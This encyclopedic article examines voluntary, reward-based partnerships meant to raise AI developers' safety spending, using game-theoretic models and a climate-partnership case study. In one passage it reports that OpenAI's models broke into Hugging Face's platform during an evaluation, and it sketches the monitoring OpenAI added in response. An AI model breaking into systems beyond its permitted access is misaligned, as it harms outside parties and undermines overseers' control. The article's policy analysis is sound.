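# Non-binding, incentive-based partnerships for AI safety investment

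## What a non-binding, incentive-based partnership is

A non-binding, incentive-based partnership for AI safety is an arrangement in which AI developers agree to work together on safety, receive something in return, and face no legal penalty if they leave or fall short. Supporters hope such partnerships will lead developers to spend more on safety than they otherwise would. Governments and companies have tried similar arrangements in climate technology, semiconductor research, chemical pollution, nuclear power and aviation. In AI, the idea mainly concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them.

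The case for offering a reward starts from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid for them. Published safety research is a public good because when a company publishes a method for catching a model that deceives its users, its rivals can use it the next day. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety because a developer pays for its safety work but captures only part of the benefit. Developers can then free ride, which means benefiting from others' spending without spending anything themselves.

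### The parts of the arrangement

Members of a non-binding partnership join by choice and can leave or break their commitments without legal penalty. They may still set goals, even numerical ones, as long as no court or regulator can punish a company for missing them. In most partnerships, members also pool research or technology by sharing test results, building tools together or reporting accidents to one another.

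A participation incentive is anything that makes joining worth more to a developer than staying out. The obvious candidates are members-only benefits, which the partnership can withhold from outsiders, such as shared tools, data or legal protection. Blomquist and colleagues use the older term "club good" for something that many can use at once but whose owners can exclude others, and give satellite networks and academic journals as examples. Safety fits this model awkwardly, because withholding a safety tool from outsiders gives developers a reason to join but leaves every non-member's models without it.

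The arrangement is easy to confuse with its neighbours.

| Arrangement | Developer chooses to take part | Reward | Developers work together | Legal penalty for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding partnership | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Bare pledge | Yes | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Subsidy | Yes | Yes | No | Only under the terms of the grant |
| Mandate | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

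OpenAI made a bare pledge in 2023 when it promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on alignment, the work of getting a system to behave as its developers intend, for superintelligent systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists this pledge among the commitments that came before today's proposals for minimum safety shares. A government grant to one laboratory for alignment research is a subsidy, because the laboratory owes some work to its funder but nothing to other developers. A law that fines developers for skipping safety tests is a mandate.

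Real cases blur these lines in two ways. Some partnerships grow into self-regulatory bodies, which an industry funds and runs to set rules for its members and check that they comply. Such a body is non-binding as long as members can leave without legal consequences, but it becomes binding once a government makes membership a condition of doing business. Many partnerships also operate under the threat of mandatory rules if voluntary action fails. A company may then join mostly to prevent those rules, rather than for the official reward.

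### Four kinds of reward

The rewards on offer to AI developers fall into four groups: money, technology and access, legal or market advantage, and reputation.

The incentive can be money. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) suggests that governments support safety research with prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once someone has developed it. The incentive can also be technology. More than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, have joined an Open Secure AI Alliance that Nvidia initiated and plan to develop protective standards for AI agents together, according to the Russian magazine Profile (*OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*). A third incentive is legal or market advantage. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 proposed making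 market access conditional on meeting global safety standards, in a statement reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A fourth is reputation. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine companies from A+ to F, using evidence that includes which voluntary commitments each company has signed.

The Venice scientists' example comes from a stricter scheme, meant for enforcement between states, but a voluntary partnership could use the same incentive. A government that bought AI services only from members would offer market access as a reward without requiring anyone to join.

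Reputation is the hardest of the four to classify, because a company that makes a bare pledge also hopes for good press. A workable rule is to count reputation as a reward only when someone outside the company grants it and can refuse to, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers can.

Money is probably the weakest incentive for the richest developers. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to prospectus figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A research grant of a few million dollars would make little difference to it. Computing power might matter more, because Anthropic expects that a shortage of it will limit growth more than a shortage of customers will, as The Indian Express reported in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* from an earlier draft of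 the prospectus.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment covers the money, staff time and computing that go into making AI systems safe, including testing, alignment research, security and grants to outside researchers. It is hard to separate in an actual budget because some spending serves both safety and the business. A security team that stops thieves from copying a model protects the public from misuse, but it also protects the company's most valuable asset. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell.

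OpenAI's new monitoring system is a good test case. In August 2026, after its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, the company extended monitoring of its most capable models. Detectors that need little computing power examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and specialised AI agents inspect suspicious cases more closely. The system is plainly meant for safety, but a company whose models break into other firms' servers also faces lawsuits and lost customers, so OpenAI might well have paid for it on commercial grounds alone.

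Blomquist and colleagues use the term "Safety-Capability Entanglement" for the general problem that some safety measures advance what models can do, and some need very capable models to work at all. Developers make the same point in their own favour. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Anthropic contends in its prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, a position The Business Times examined in *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. On the broadest reading of that argument, almost everything a frontier developer does would count as safety investment, so the category would be useless for judging a partnership.

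Gan, drawing on earlier work about monitoring, notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A partnership that rewards safety spending therefore gives its members a reason to relabel existing work as safety research.

### What developers spend now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three measures the public could use to follow AI development. The best public figure for safety's share comes from Anthropic, which devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety work in a sample week in July, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Anthropic calls the figure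 conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

A second figure from the post, 12%, is less useful because two accounts interpret it differently. Soni took it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carry out themselves, while EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), took it as AI-driven work's share of all research computing.

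The 6% suggests that Anthropic spent very roughly $390 million on safety computing in the first half of 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in those months, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express. Gan calculates from the company's financial statements that at least 73% of its compute spending in that period went to something other than paying customers. The estimate assumes that all of that 73% was research and that the July week was typical. The real number could be some way off, because the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use, and one week is a small sample. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

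OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20% share it pledged to alignment in 2023. It measures extra computing on top of whatever the monitored models use. The Spanish site Xataka explains in *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* that OpenAI is not claiming to devote 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. The 5% safety share of all computing in Gan's paper is an assumption in his model rather than evidence.

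Evidence on staff and publications is even thinner. Thezvi, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports a headcount of about 5,300 in September 2026, but this covers the whole company and doesn't show how many people work on safety. Bengio and colleagues estimated that 1–3% of AI publications were on safety, but that estimate is several years old and couldn't include work that companies don't publish.

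The Future of Life Institute's index offers a wider comparison, but of developers' practices rather than their spending. In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The domain closest to safety investment is existential safety, which includes technical safety research and support for outside researchers, and the top grade there was a D+. A developer could spend heavily on safety and still score badly if, for instance, it has no credible plan for controlling far more capable systems.

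No frontier developer appears to publish an audited safety budget. Anthropic's move towards a stock-market listing looked like the best chance of getting one, since a company must show investors its accounts before selling them shares. According to The Indian Express, the draft prospectus did not disclose what Anthropic spends on safety research, although the company told investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026. Gan examines the compute accounts in that filing and finds some safety work grouped with research, model development and free use, but not listed separately. The financial magazine Barron's selected the most striking figures from a later version of nearly 440 pages, and Mint's reprint of the article, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, includes no safety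 budget. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor how it allocates compute. If they publish their findings, outsiders will have a safety figure that the company did not produce alone.

This gap is a serious obstacle to judging any partnership. The test is additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the partnership, and nobody can measure an increase in spending without knowing where it started. Totals can also mislead because of crowding out, which happens when members spend less of their own money because the partnership spends for them. If a partnership pays $50 million for tests that its members would have paid for themselves, its accounts show $50 million of safety investment even though no additional testing took place.

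### The mandatory alternative

Some people who distrust voluntary schemes would instead require developers to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. The best-known share comes from Bengio and colleagues, who called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. The Venice scientists later chose the same fraction as the eventual target for a set of international research funds. If this share were required by law, a developer with a research budget of $3 billion would have to show $1 billion of qualifying work or face a penalty.

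Bengio and colleagues called for the one-third figure but did not propose making it a legal requirement. They wanted legal force only for other measures, such as compulsory risk assessments, liability for foreseeable harm and licences for exceptionally capable systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closer to a spending mandate by proposing minimum shares of computing power for safety research, as summarised by Gan.

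Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of one third. The two are not strictly comparable, since one is a share of computing in a single week and the other a share of a whole research budget with ethics included, but no plausible adjustment for salaries or overlapping work obviously closes the gap. Closing it would also leave less for other uses. In Gan's model, every unit of computing moved into safety comes from customers or from capability research. Raising safety from 5% to 14.8% of a developer's computing by taking only from customers cuts their share from 45% to 35.2%. A mandate imposes such losses, whereas a voluntary partnership would have to offer rewards that make up for them.

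The usual argument for voluntary partnerships is speed. Bengio and colleagues, who want binding rules, still ask companies to publish commitments "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". Another argument is flexibility, since a statute that lists today's safety techniques may not cover next year's. Partnerships can also include more developers. A national law is hard to apply to foreign companies, but a partnership could in principle admit all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, which come from the United States, China and Europe.

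People who prefer targets answer that voluntary promises don't last. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, some citing what competitors might do. This is strong evidence against pledges with no incentives attached, but weaker evidence against partnerships that reward their members, because a company that dropped its pledge had no members-only benefit to lose. The worry about competitors also supports the case for equal burdens. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does, and a rule that binds everyone is the most direct way to meet that condition.

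The flexibility argument may be weaker than it looks. Gan examines what a regulator loses by fixing constant shares of computing before anyone knows how safety research will turn out. In the ten versions of his model where safety work does not also advance capability, the fixed rule left catastrophe risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator could have achieved. Where safety work did advance capability, the gap was 7.2 to 10.7 points. His starting risks are judgments rather than estimates, so the absolute numbers deserve little weight. The contrast still suggests that the main problem with a fixed target is the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work, which a voluntary partnership that pays for safety work also has to do.

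### Four questions for any partnership

How much a partnership changes depends partly on who joins. It may change little if its members already took safety seriously. It also matters whether the members form a stable coalition, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A small coalition can be stable while the developers with the worst safety records stay outside it.

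An account of what the members gained should separate benefits that the partnership could withhold from those that outsiders also enjoyed, and should include whether members were partly responding to a background threat.

What did they commit to? Commitments range from attending meetings to spending a stated sum, and a vague one is hard to break.

Additionality is the change that the partnership caused. Measuring it requires comparing what members spent with what they would have spent on their own, or at least with what similar companies outside the partnership did over the same years.

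## When joining and spending pay: a worked model

Economists developed much of the theory of voluntary agreements by studying pollution. An example with five imaginary AI developers shows how it applies to safety. Each developer chooses whether to spend 1 unit, perhaps $100 million, on safety research. The research is worth 0.4 units to each of the five, including the one that paid for it, because rivals can use published methods. That developer also gets a private benefit of 0.3 units, such as from fewer failures in its own products.

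A developer that spends 1 unit alone gets back 0.7, a net loss of 0.3. If all five spend 1 unit, each gets back 5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.3, a net gain of 1.3.

| Developers spending | Net gain of each spender | Gain of each non-spender | Total gain of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | – | 6.5 |

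Each developer that spends raises the group's total gain by 1.3, but each is 0.3 better off holding back, whatever the others do. For example, if the other four spend, the fifth gains 1.3 by joining them and 1.6 by holding back. Five developers that cared only about profit would all hold back and gain nothing.

The numbers are invented. The example assumes that the developers are identical, that everyone can see who has spent, and that the fifth unit of research is as useful as the first.

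The private benefit may indeed be too small. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers, courts and regulators usually push companies to make safe products. These pressures look weaker for AI because buyers can't easily judge how risky a system is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

Askell and colleagues also list five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is trust, and the other four correspond roughly to numbers in the table. Cooperation is easier when companies gain a lot by cooperating (1.3 each here), lose little if the others let them down (0.3), gain little by letting the others down (also 0.3), and lose a lot if no one cooperates. The example is pessimistic on the last condition, because if all five developers spend nothing, they only miss a gain. If they expected a serious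 accident instead, each would have more reason to cooperate.

### Why only two developers join

Suppose the developers can now sign an agreement whose members do whatever is best for the members as a group. In a group of two, each unit spent returns 2 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1 to the members, so they gain by spending. A lone member gets back only 0.7 per unit, so if everyone else leaves, the last member stops spending.

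A coalition of two is stable. Each member gains 0.1, and if either left, the other would stop spending and both would get nothing. The three outsiders gain 0.8 each, and one that joined as the third member would gain only 0.5, so they stay out. Larger coalitions are unstable. In a coalition of three, for example, a member can raise its gain from 0.5 to 0.8 by leaving while the other two keep spending. Having no coalition is also stable, since the first developer to sign would be alone and gain nothing.

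The assumption about the lone member matters because if one developer were known to keep spending on principle, its partner could leave and gain 0.4 instead of 0.1. A developer that promises to invest in safety whatever others do therefore gives up its only means of keeping a partner.

This reasoning comes from research on environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without them. Likewise, if the example had twenty developers and the same benefits, the stable coalition would still have two members, although each developer would gain 7.3 if all twenty spent.

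Barrett reached the same conclusion in a second model, where countries meet repeatedly. With repetition, the other four developers could threaten to stop spending for good if the fifth ever stopped. This could deter the fifth, which would get 1.6 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 1.3 every time. But carrying out the threat would also hurt the four, so they would be tempted to forgive the fifth and start again. Barrett allowed only agreements that survive this temptation.

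The size of a stable coalition depends on the problem. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) used a game with the same basic structure as the five-developer example and concluded that full cooperation is possible among 200 countries on some problems but not even among three on others. If the shared benefit in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.15, all five developers form a stable coalition, because the remaining members would lose money on safety research if anyone left. Full membership is therefore easier to sustain when it achieves less, and in this case each member gains only 0.05.

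### Paying for spending and paying for signatures

The partnership now adds a members-only benefit, such as access to shared computing, and gives it only to developers that spend. Without the benefit, spending left each developer 0.3 worse off than not spending, so any benefit worth more than 0.3 makes spending the better choice regardless of what the others do. All five developers then join and spend.

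A smaller benefit is wasted. At 0.2, a third developer would gain 0.7 by joining and 0.8 by staying out, so the coalition still has two members. The sponsor pays a total of 0.4 to two developers that would have spent anyway, and additionality is zero. At 0.35, the sponsor pays 1.75 and gets three more units of research than the coalition of two would have produced, at a cost of about 0.58 per additional unit. Dividing the payment by all five units would give 0.35, which understates the cost of the additional research.

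If the partnership gives the same benefit merely for signing, all five developers sign, because signing costs nothing. Each then faces the same choice about spending as before, so safety investment stays where it was despite full membership. Something similar may have happened among American electric utilities. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) describes a voluntary climate programme in which some utilities achieved substantial results and others engaged only in "symbolic cooperation". It quotes an earlier analysis which found that most voluntary agreements had no explicit way to punish the symbolic members, and sometimes no way even to identify them.

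A reward for spending can become a reward for signing if the partnership doesn't check whether members have merely relabelled existing work. In *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) complained that economists had neglected the obvious point that even voluntary policies need enforcement. Checking costs money, however. If audits cost each member 0.1, a benefit of 0.35 falls to 0.25, which is too little to bring in all five.

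The benefit can also be knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact between two rivals. The rival that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. The pact is self-enforcing because the leader can stop sharing if its rival breaks it.

### The threat of a mandatory rule

A background threat can serve the same purpose as a reward. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical companies that emit 10 units of pollution each. A regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16 and will tax every unit at $4 if the companies don't make the cut themselves. If they split the cut equally, each earns $96. If one makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. If neither acts, the tax leaves each with $64.

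One company will make the whole cut, because $84 is better than $64, and the other will free ride, because $100 is better than $96. Dawson and Segerson show that this pattern holds for any number of identical companies. The industry can always meet the target voluntarily, but the only stable coalition that does so is the smallest one whose members are better off than under the tax. This is also wasteful, since a few companies make deep, expensive cuts while the rest make none.

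The same logic applies to the five developers if a government will impose a harmful rule on all of them unless at least four spend on safety. A member of a group of four gains 0.3 units by leaving, even if the other three keep spending. If the rule would leave each developer 1 unit worse off, the member stays as long as it thinks its leaving has more than a 30% chance of bringing in the rule. If the rule would leave each developer 3 units worse off, the chance only has to be more than 10%. The fifth developer still stays out and gains 1.6 units.

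Governments may prefer threats to rewards because a threat that works costs them almost nothing. But the threat brings in only as many developers as the government demands, while a reward above 0.3 brings in all five. Unlike a reward, the threat can also fail completely. If no other developer is spending, one developer's unit will not prevent the rule, so that developer has no reason to start. Dawson and Segerson found the same possibility when they made the target in their two-company example stricter.

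The likelihood of legislation matters as well as its cost. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that a regulator and a single company can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and that the company generally cuts more pollution when legislation is more likely. With several companies, free riding makes an agreement less likely. This suggests that AI developers should voluntarily invest less in safety if they come to believe that a government has lost interest in regulating them, even if the partnership hasn't changed.

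### When developers are racing

In the five-developer example, safety costs money but doesn't slow anyone down. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a case in which precautions also slow developers down. Two developers race through about 100 rounds of work towards a prize far larger than anything they earn along the way. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. If the winner has skipped precautions, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained, and the risk grows with the number of rounds in which it skipped them.

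Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two careless developers reach the prize sooner, so it is worth 1.5 times as much per round, but they keep it only if no disaster occurs. Both would do better by being careful if the risk of disaster exceeded 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. But a careless developer always beats a careful one. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever rivals are doing best, so in their model careful work spreads only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. If the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers end up careless although all would be better off careful.

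Han and colleagues then let the two developers sign a pledge to work carefully, which takes effect only if both sign. The paper compares five strategies.

| Strategy | Signs the pledge | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Careful signer | Yes | Works carefully if the other also signs, carelessly otherwise |
| Punishing signer | Yes | Does the same, but also slows down a partner that breaks the pledge |
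| False signer | Yes | Works carelessly anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Works carelessly |
| Careful outsider | No | Works carefully |

Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low. Punishing signers dominate in the lower part of the range between 33% and 78%, where developers would otherwise be careless because their private interests conflict with the shared interest. At higher risks, careful outsiders dominate. The pledge therefore reduces careless development where it most harms the developers themselves, but not where the gain in speed outweighs the risk.

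The result depends on how much punishing a cheat slows the punisher. Sanctions work well when a signer loses 0.3 of a step per round to slow a cheat by a full step, but false signers can survive when the punisher also loses a full step. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside institution punished cheats instead, though weaker penalties did less to prevent carelessness.

A pledge with no sanction would give developers no reason to keep it. A developer could sign in bad faith, let its partner work carefully, and race ahead at full speed to take the prize, as it would have done without the pledge. Although the paper's title calls them "voluntary", the model's commitments are binding once made, and Han and colleagues expect them to be enforced by legal contracts, which a non-binding partnership lacks.

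A non-binding partnership can still punish a member that cheats by taking away a members-only benefit. An earlier paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), mentions refusing to share or collaborate as one way to slow down a careless rival. Expelling a cheat from a pool of shared computing would slow it down without involving a court. But expulsion would do little to a developer with far more computing power than the rest of the pool, and the leading developer may well have that much.

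### Rewards compared with penalties

That earlier paper models the same race without a pledge. Instead, some careful developers slow down careless rivals, or speed up other careful developers by sharing staff and knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

When the risk was between 33% and 78%, penalties usually prevented carelessness at least as well as rewards. Penalties can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. A reward has to speed up the partner by more than it slows the rewarder, and it outperformed a penalty only when it slowed the rewarder a lot but sped up the partner by much more. In one such case, the rewarder gives up 1.5 steps per round to add 3 to its partner's speed. By the paper's formula, rewarders then tend to displace careless developers once the risk exceeds about 44%, while careful developers that give no rewards tend to do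 so only above 78%.

Rewards also have a free-rider problem. A careful developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that helps in return, so rewarders stay rare even when their presence encourages others to work carefully. This counts against partnerships that expect rival developers to reward one another at their own expense. A government or foundation can fund rewards without falling behind, because it is not in the race.

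Han and colleagues see rewards as the safer choice when a technology's risk is unknown, because strong penalties can discourage fast development even where the risk is low, while rewards in the model do not. They see penalties as potentially the stronger tool for technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

However, their definition of over-regulation counts a disaster only as a loss to the developer that caused it. If the disaster also harmed the public, careless development would be acceptable at far fewer levels of risk, and the argument against penalties would be weaker.

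In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which suggests that the developers most in need of a reason to join are the ones falling behind. The experiment is a simplified game, though, and real companies have boards, lawyers and customers. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, but that alone is no reason to expect them to settle on safety. In the earlier Han paper, a strategy of starting carefully and then copying the rival's last move did nothing to make development safer.

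### How help can backfire

Crowding out can't happen in the original example, because each unit of research is worth the same however much others have already done. Suppose instead that the first two units are worth 0.4 to every developer and later ones only 0.1. Without help, two developers form a coalition and pay for two units. If a partnership then pays for two units from its own fund, another unit would bring the pair 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5 but cost them 1, so they stop spending and the total stays at two units. Economists have tried to measure this effect at Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers.

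A partnership is less exposed to this if it pays for research that members wouldn't have bought, or only for spending above their previous level. The second approach requires a reliable figure for previous spending, which frontier developers don't publish.

The other danger is that safer tools encourage developers to take more risks. In the race model, if a careless developer faces an 80% risk of disaster, careful work spreads and no disaster occurs. If a partnership then shares a tool that cuts the risk of careless development to 60%, carelessness becomes the winning strategy, and the winner's risk of disaster rises from zero to 60%. The model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that careful developers face no risk. Still, a tool that makes an accident less likely for a given level of care can make accidents more common if developers respond by taking less care.

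Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study the trade-off behind this problem, although their model concerns states racing to use a dangerous military technology. Each state can make the technology safer or improve its chances of winning. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Competitors in those races would also be most tempted to use a gain in safety to go faster.

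Their results also matter for partnerships that share information about the capabilities of members' systems. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Openness reduces risk overall unless small leads are highly decisive. Sharing test results could therefore make two evenly matched developers less careful, even if it helps everyone else.

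Sharing technology could also encourage states to use it too early. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states use a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits unless it catches up with the leader. Help that closes the gap could remove its reason to wait. This conflicts with the 2026 experiment, where being behind encouraged unsafe choices. A partnership that shares safety tools but not general capabilities might avoid the conflict, if it can tell the two apart.

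### What the models leave out

These models are better at showing what would have to be true for a partnership to work than at predicting how much it would achieve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all encourage it. The premise of a race is also questionable. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants often do better than the first company in a market because they can learn from its research and face less regulatory uncertainty. If being first is worth little, developers have less reason to cut corners and need a smaller reward for being careful.

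The models also assume that companies want only money or victory. Askell and colleagues use this assumption as a worst case. They consider it implausible because executives, employees and investors may care about the people a company's products affect. In the five-developer example, a developer that valued doing the right thing at more than 0.3 would spend on safety even without a partnership.

The table also includes only the five developers' gains, not the public's, so a coalition of all five could still spend too little if most of the harm from an accident fell on other people. In the model, each unit of spending always buys a unit of useful research, which is not guaranteed in practice.

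Differences between developers may matter most in practice. Suppose one of the five has customers who care a lot about reliability, so its private benefit is 0.7 instead of 0.3. It gets back 1.1 for every unit it spends, so it will invest in safety without the partnership. If the partnership offers a benefit of 0.2 for spending, this developer has good reason to accept, but the offer doesn't change what it does. A developer with a private benefit of 0.1 would need an offer of more than 0.5 to start investing.

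## The Asia-Pacific climate partnership, 2005 to 2011

The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate tried to reduce pollution by sharing technology instead of setting mandatory targets. Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced it in July 2005 and launched it in Sydney in January 2006. Canada joined in October 2007. The partnership was a large test of this approach because its six founders produced 48% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Asia-Pacific Partnership holds its first meeting*.

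### Its place beside the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that set legally binding emission limits for industrialised countries, had come into force a few months before the announcement. Japan, for example, had to emit 6% less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. China, India and South Korea had ratified the treaty but had no limits to meet, and the United States and Australia had refused to ratify it.

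In 1997, before the treaty was adopted, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that left out commitments by developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Innovation Reform Project's *Toward an Indo-Pacific Clean Energy Framework* (2022) traces the partnership to these two objections. The partnership avoided both by treating all members alike and requiring nothing of them.

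The Asia-Pacific Partnership's *Charter* (2006) describes the partnership's purposes as "intended to complement but not replace the Kyoto Protocol". However, IEMA's *Surprise US-China climate pact meets with scepticism* (2005) reported that Australia's prime minister, John Howard, called the new pact fairer and more effective than Kyoto.

The members had different reasons for joining. China and India could hope for cleaner technology without accepting limits on their growth. The United States and Australia got a climate policy that was consistent with their refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol.

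Japan was the last founder to join and the only one with a Kyoto limit, so its reasons were more complicated. White House officials had feared that Japan would push for emission targets. But Japanese industry liked a voluntary scheme that included China and the United States, two big trading partners with no Kyoto limits. The Japanese government also wanted to spread efficient Japanese technology abroad and stay on good terms with Washington.

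### What the members promised and paid

The charter required so little of members that it would have been hard to break, and they had little reason to leave. They were to exchange information, identify obstacles to cleaner technology and work on projects together, but each decided for itself how to take part. The charter contained no emissions target, not even an aspirational one. A member could leave by giving 90 days' written notice.

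The charter also made funding voluntary, with each member contributing what it chose and normally covering its own costs. There was no compulsory common fund, and the charter did not require anyone to total the seven governments' spending. At the Sydney launch, Howard pledged A$100 million over five years, and the United States said it would ask Congress for $52 million for the next financial year. Neither figure is a record of what the two governments eventually paid.

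Even Australia's pledge of A$100 million was small for the task. Divided evenly among the 175 projects the partnership had approved by late 2009, it comes to about A$570,000 each, which might pay for a study or a training course but not for rebuilding a power station.

The founders of the Asia-Pacific Partnership believed it didn't need to pay for power stations. McGee and Taplin (2009), in *The role of the Asia Pacific Partnership in discursive contestation*, describe an approach in which governments spend limited public money on correcting "informational failures" and leave trade to spread the technology. On this view, a factory will buy cleaner equipment once its managers know that it exists and works, so the government only has to inform them.

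The charter also made no benefit conditional on spending. A government that contributed nothing had the same vote as one that contributed millions. This arrangement resembles the scheme in the worked model that rewards developers merely for signing.

### How the partnership chose its projects

Businesses took part from the beginning. At the Sydney launch, 15 cabinet ministers met 45 senior executives, according to Japan for Sustainability. The partnership then set up eight task forces, each with members from government and industry. A fact sheet from the Asia-Pacific Partnership lists who led them in 2009. The last column of the table shows which task forces later moved to a successor partnership.

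| Task force | Chair | Co-chair | Set to continue after 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Australia | United States | No |
| Buildings and appliances | South Korea | United States | No |
| Cement | Japan | Canada | Yes |
| Cleaner fossil energy | Australia | China | No |
| Coal mining | United States | India | No |
| Power generation and transmission | United States | China | Yes |
| Renewable energy and distributed generation | Canada | Australia | No |
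| Steel | Japan | India | Yes |

Each task force chose its own priorities and wrote an action plan. A committee of government representatives then approved the projects by consensus, so any member could block a project. The task forces began this work in Berkeley, California, in April 2006. By October the committee had approved all eight plans, which together contained nearly 100 projects.

Six months is a short time to set up new international research in seven or eight industries, so some of the projects may have been existing work under a new name. The charter included a plan to build on "existing bilateral and multilateral initiatives", and the United States already belonged to separate international partnerships on carbon storage, hydrogen and methane.

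At their October 2009 meeting in Shanghai, ministers counted 175 projects on the growing list, including 22 "flagships". This count is the partnership's best-known result, but it measures activity rather than emissions. According to the fact sheet, early projects were mostly assessments of whole industries, training, searches for best practice, and technology research and demonstration. It lists, for example, a health and safety strategy for coal mines, which could be very valuable to miners without reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

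Supporters credited the partnership with training cement plant operators to save energy, helping power plant managers run their plants more efficiently and bringing solar panels closer to commercial use. This work may plausibly have cut emissions, but estimating by how many tonnes would have required checking what the operators and managers did differently afterwards.

### What happened in steel

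Steel is a good place to look for results because a mill's energy use is measurable and, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2008), the members produced more than 60% of the world's crude steel.

The task force compiled a catalogue of the best equipment and practices for saving energy and reducing pollution. *The State-of-the-Art Clean Technologies (SOACT) for Steelmaking Handbook*, by Hasanbeigi, Price and McKane, covers both commercial and emerging technologies. An American government laboratory and the American steel industry's trade association prepared the handbook for all the member countries to use.

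Three surveys accompanied the handbook and its workshops. One asked how widely mills already used the technologies, another compared mills' energy use, and the third looked for barriers to adoption. The energy survey required every mill to count the same processes. Otherwise a mill that bought its coke, the processed coal used in blast furnaces, would look more efficient than one that made its own. Fujiwara (2007), in *The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate*, thought benchmarks like these might contribute to climate cooperation well beyond the seven members.

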